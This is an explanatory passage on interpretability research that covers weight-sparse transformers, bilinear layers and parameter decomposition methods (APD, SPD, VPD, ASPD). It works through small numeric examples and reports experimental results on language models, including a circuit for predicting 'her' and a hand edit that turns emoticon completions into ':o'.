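### Networks designed to have readable weights

Another option is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for the task. The remaining circuits often contained units for natural concepts, with a few easily interpreted connections.

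Pearce and colleagues (2024) worked with bilinear layers, which change the function that each unit computes. Instead of applying a function such as max(0, z) to one weighted sum, a bilinear unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

```
output = (w · x) × (v · x) = xᵀ B x
B = (w vᵀ + v wᵀ) / 2
```

An expression of the form xᵀ B x is called a quadratic form. The matrix B has one entry for each pair of inputs, which gives the weight on their product. Because B is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors e_i, each of length one, with eigenvalues λ_i, and the output is

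```
output = sum over i of λ_i × (e_i · x)²
```

So each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue gives how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. Suppose w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that the unit computes x1 × x2. Then B has zeros on its diagonal and 0.5 in the other two places, and its eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Contribution for the input (3, 1) |
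| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −0.5 | −0.5 × 2 = −1 |

The total is 3, which is 3 × 1. You can tell from the eigenvectors, without running any inputs, that the unit responds positively when its inputs are alike and negatively when they are opposite.

The same calculation works for a class score that adds up hundreds of bilinear units, because their B matrices can be added. Among inputs of a fixed length, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the highest score. Activation maximisation would search for this eigenvector and miss the patterns shown by the others. An ordinary layer has no single matrix like this, because different inputs switch on different units.

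But the eigenvectors describe only one layer at a time. The output of two bilinear layers in a row depends on products of four inputs, which a matrix can't represent. Most existing language models don't use bilinear layers, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

### Splitting weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on networks that people have already trained. It rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

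```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + ...
```

Each term is a rank-one matrix. It computes one number, v · x, from the incoming activations x and multiplies the direction u by that number. There can be more terms than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The small network that computes |x1 − x2| has a first-layer matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). One way to split it is:

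```
part A = [ 1  −1 ]        part B = [  0   0 ]
         [ 0   0 ]                 [ −1   1 ]
```

For the input (3, 1), removing part A changes the output from 2 to 0. Removing part B changes nothing, because the second unit's activation is zero either way. For (1, 4), only removing part B changes the output.

A matrix has endless decompositions, and most of them are meaningless. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three requirements for a good one:

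- **Faithfulness**: the parts add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality**: the network needs as few parts as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity**: each part involves as little of the network's machinery as possible.

Simplicity rules out treating the whole network as one part, and minimality rules out treating every weight as a separate part, because the network would then need a huge number of parts for each input.

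### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published their version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the network's output, keeps only the top few parts, and trains them to reproduce it. It also penalises parts that spread over more layers or have a higher rank than necessary. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has units.

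APD was impractical for larger networks. Each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many parts to keep per input, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. APD used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, and gradients can be a poor guide to what happens when a part is removed.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. Their version (SPD) uses rank-one parts, each within a single matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Instead of relying on gradients, SPD learns which parts it can remove:

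1. For each part, a learned function estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input.
2. The method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by g + (1 − g) × r.
3. It runs the network with the altered weights and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises high importance values, and any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

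The method always keeps a part with an importance of 1 at full strength. It can set a part with an importance of 0 to any strength from absent to full, so the output has to stay the same across that whole range.

Testing many combinations matters because parts can cancel out. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both should count as important. SPD recovered the mechanisms of all the toy networks used to test APD, and of two harder ones on which APD struggled.

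Random tests can still miss damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 parts have an importance of 0, and half of them each add 0.01 to a score while the other half each subtract 0.01. If the method scales them randomly, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.09. But keeping all the parts that add and removing all the parts that subtract raises the score by 5.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added a search for the combinations of changes to the unimportant parts that most disrupt the output. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), finds these combinations by adjusting the parts' strengths with gradient ascent. It then trains the parts and their importance values to withstand the disruption.

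VPD also penalises parts that are important too often. The matrix in the small network is itself rank one, because it equals u vᵀ with u = v = (1, −1). It could therefore be a single part that handles two different cases, x1 > x2 and x2 > x1. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one part did two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of v · x. The new penalty for a part is roughly

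```
n × log2(1 + n)
```

where n is the number of inputs on which the part is important. With 50 inputs of each kind, the single part has a penalty of 100 × log2(101), or about 666. Parts A and B together have a penalty of 2 × 50 × log2(51), or about 567, so the method prefers to separate the two cases.

### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, all but the ones that convert tokens to and from vectors. The method could have used up to 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 of them were important at each token.

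To find out how well the parts reproduced the model, they measured the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They also worked out how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss:

| Parts used | Loss | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
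| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So the important parts alone predict text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training, which means they leave out much of what it learned. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the comparable figure was 10% when a sparse autoencoder replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although models of such different sizes are hard to compare.

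The decomposition was much less robust to deliberate attacks, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts change the model's output drastically. In a search for such combinations, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

It isn't obvious how much robustness to require. In the example with 1,000 tiny effects, an attacker can combine the effects, but calling every part important would make the explanation useless. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing the removals that people are likely to make in practice, but say they don't have a fully satisfying answer.

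### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the model's four feed-forward layers. When they replaced all four layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active elements. This held for three ways of counting active elements, including the total number of active parameters.

But VPD had been trained to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer separately. When both methods were trained and tested on a range of matching objectives, VPD no longer outperformed the transcoders on all of them, though it performed more consistently when the test differed from the training objective. The evidence therefore doesn't show that splitting the weights always gives a sparser account of a model.

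In a test of interpretability, a language model was given several texts on which a part was important and one on which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out. When importance values below 0.1 were ignored, the parts scored about as well as entries from ordinary transcoders. They scored better than entries from transcoders trained on the final output.

The clearest advantage was in feature splitting, the tendency of a larger dictionary to replace one general feature with several narrow ones. When the transcoder dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number in use grew almost in proportion. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts at every size tested, from half to four times the original capacity. (This count leaves out parts that are active less than once in a million tokens.)

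The requirement that unimportant parts can be left on at any strength helps explain this. Suppose VPD produced a separate part for every sentence, each giving the right output on its own. Using one part at a time would work, but leaving the others partly on would ruin the output. An ordinary transcoder doesn't have to meet this requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, but these were toy networks and small language models.

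VPD can also decompose attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and researchers usually study heads one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts that made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. When they removed parts from a matrix containing one of the pair, only removing that one greatly reduced this attention. Someone who studied only the head that attends to recent tokens most strongly would have missed much of the mechanism.

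### How the model predicts "her"

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts that mattered to this prediction, again testing damaging combinations, and were left with 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each part affected later ones. The two strongest routes to the answer were:

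- Parts in the first feed-forward layer respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost", where another part raises the score for "her". Removing that last part from the model changes its top prediction to "his".
- Parts in the third feed-forward layer respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

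When they repeated the search without damaging combinations, they found only six parts, which almost exactly matched these two routes. The six parts were not the whole explanation, although on their own they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. When the search for damaging combinations could alter all the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the 150 parts protected, it fell only to 0.443.

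The six parts are therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model also uses many others, for example to suppress different answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier work on finding circuits has the same problem, because researchers looked for parts that suffice without testing what the rest can do. They don't try to explain all 150 parts. Their full graph gives the strength of each connection for this sentence but not the function that connects the parts, so you couldn't use it to compute the model's answer.

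The researchers compared the princess graph with one for a similar sentence about a prince. Of the 150 parts in the princess graph, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the prince graph, but the parts that represent femaleness did not. When they ran the princess sentence with only the six main parts from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore use male pronouns by default unless the sentence contains evidence against them.

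### Editing a part by hand

If a part has a clear role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and barely or not at all active on the same characters elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one for the letter "o". They wanted the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o", without changing how it uses colons in ordinary text.

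The edit worked but had some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to the weights. When trained on ten examples, LoRA was better than the manual edit at predicting "o" without disturbing the surrounding text, but not when they measured changes across the whole dataset. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures.

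Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and admit that they chose a task that a few parts seemed to serve exclusively. The result still supports their reading of the part, because they predicted the effect of the change before making it. They also used the emoticon part to choose LoRA's training examples, so LoRA had some help from the decomposition in the comparison.

### The role of data

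Parameter decomposition still needs data. It runs the network on inputs to learn which parts are important for each one, and the results can depend on those inputs.

Suppose again that x1 is larger than x2 in all the data for the small network, so part B is never important. Because of faithfulness, part B's weights would still be somewhere in the decomposition, but nothing in the data would lead the method to separate them into a meaningful part. Someone who looked only at the important parts could miss them.

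To work out what a part does, people also have to look at the texts on which it is important, and this can go wrong in the same ways as describing a unit from its top examples. In one case, the automatic description missed that a part was important before object pronouns.

The function that estimates importance is itself a neural network. Its eight layers have about 400 million weights, calculated from its published dimensions, which is six times as many parameters as the language model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues want to scale VPD to larger models, and expect to need better importance functions and better searches for damaging combinations.

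### Parts tied to activation features

A method from September 2026 uses activations to decide how to split the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a matrix has too many possible decompositions for the weights alone to determine the right one. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each rank-one part with a feature in the network's activations:

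```
f = sparse encoding of the activations
gate_c = 1 if f_c > 0, otherwise 0
predicted output = sum over c of gate_c × (v_c · x) × u_c
```

The encoding works like a sparse autoencoder, with a fixed average number of active entries. When entry c is active, part c is switched on. Training requires the entries to reconstruct the activations, and the active parts to reproduce the output of the weight matrix. A part therefore gets its meaning from a feature it reads or writes. The method also compares outputs at the matrix, rather than measuring how a change affects the model's final answer many layers later.

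Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on one weight matrix in each of three language models. The table shows how often a language model could find the odd one out among five examples, where guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

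They also removed selected parts of the weights to change one chosen feature, and measured how much that feature changed relative to the others. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

These results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work well on larger models, at least when applied to one matrix at a time. But they come from a paper presenting a competing method, and VPD has many settings to tune. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD raised its scores only to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24, so most of the difference must have another cause. The results for Qwen-3-8B also cover only one matrix.

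Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They looked for a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In one attention head, they found a part for names and another for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Other parts passed on the information that a name had already appeared, which helps the model avoid repeating it. Some parts were too general. One represented "token following a name", but the circuit needs "token following John".

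ASPD gives up some of what made parameter decomposition different from activation-based methods. It drops the training terms that make the parts add up to the original weights and those that test the parts with many different combinations removed, because Cao and colleagues found that these terms had mixed or negative effects. They treat transcoders as a special case of ASPD. The encoder determines when each part is active, so if it learns a combined entry such as "red square", ASPD will produce a part for that combination.
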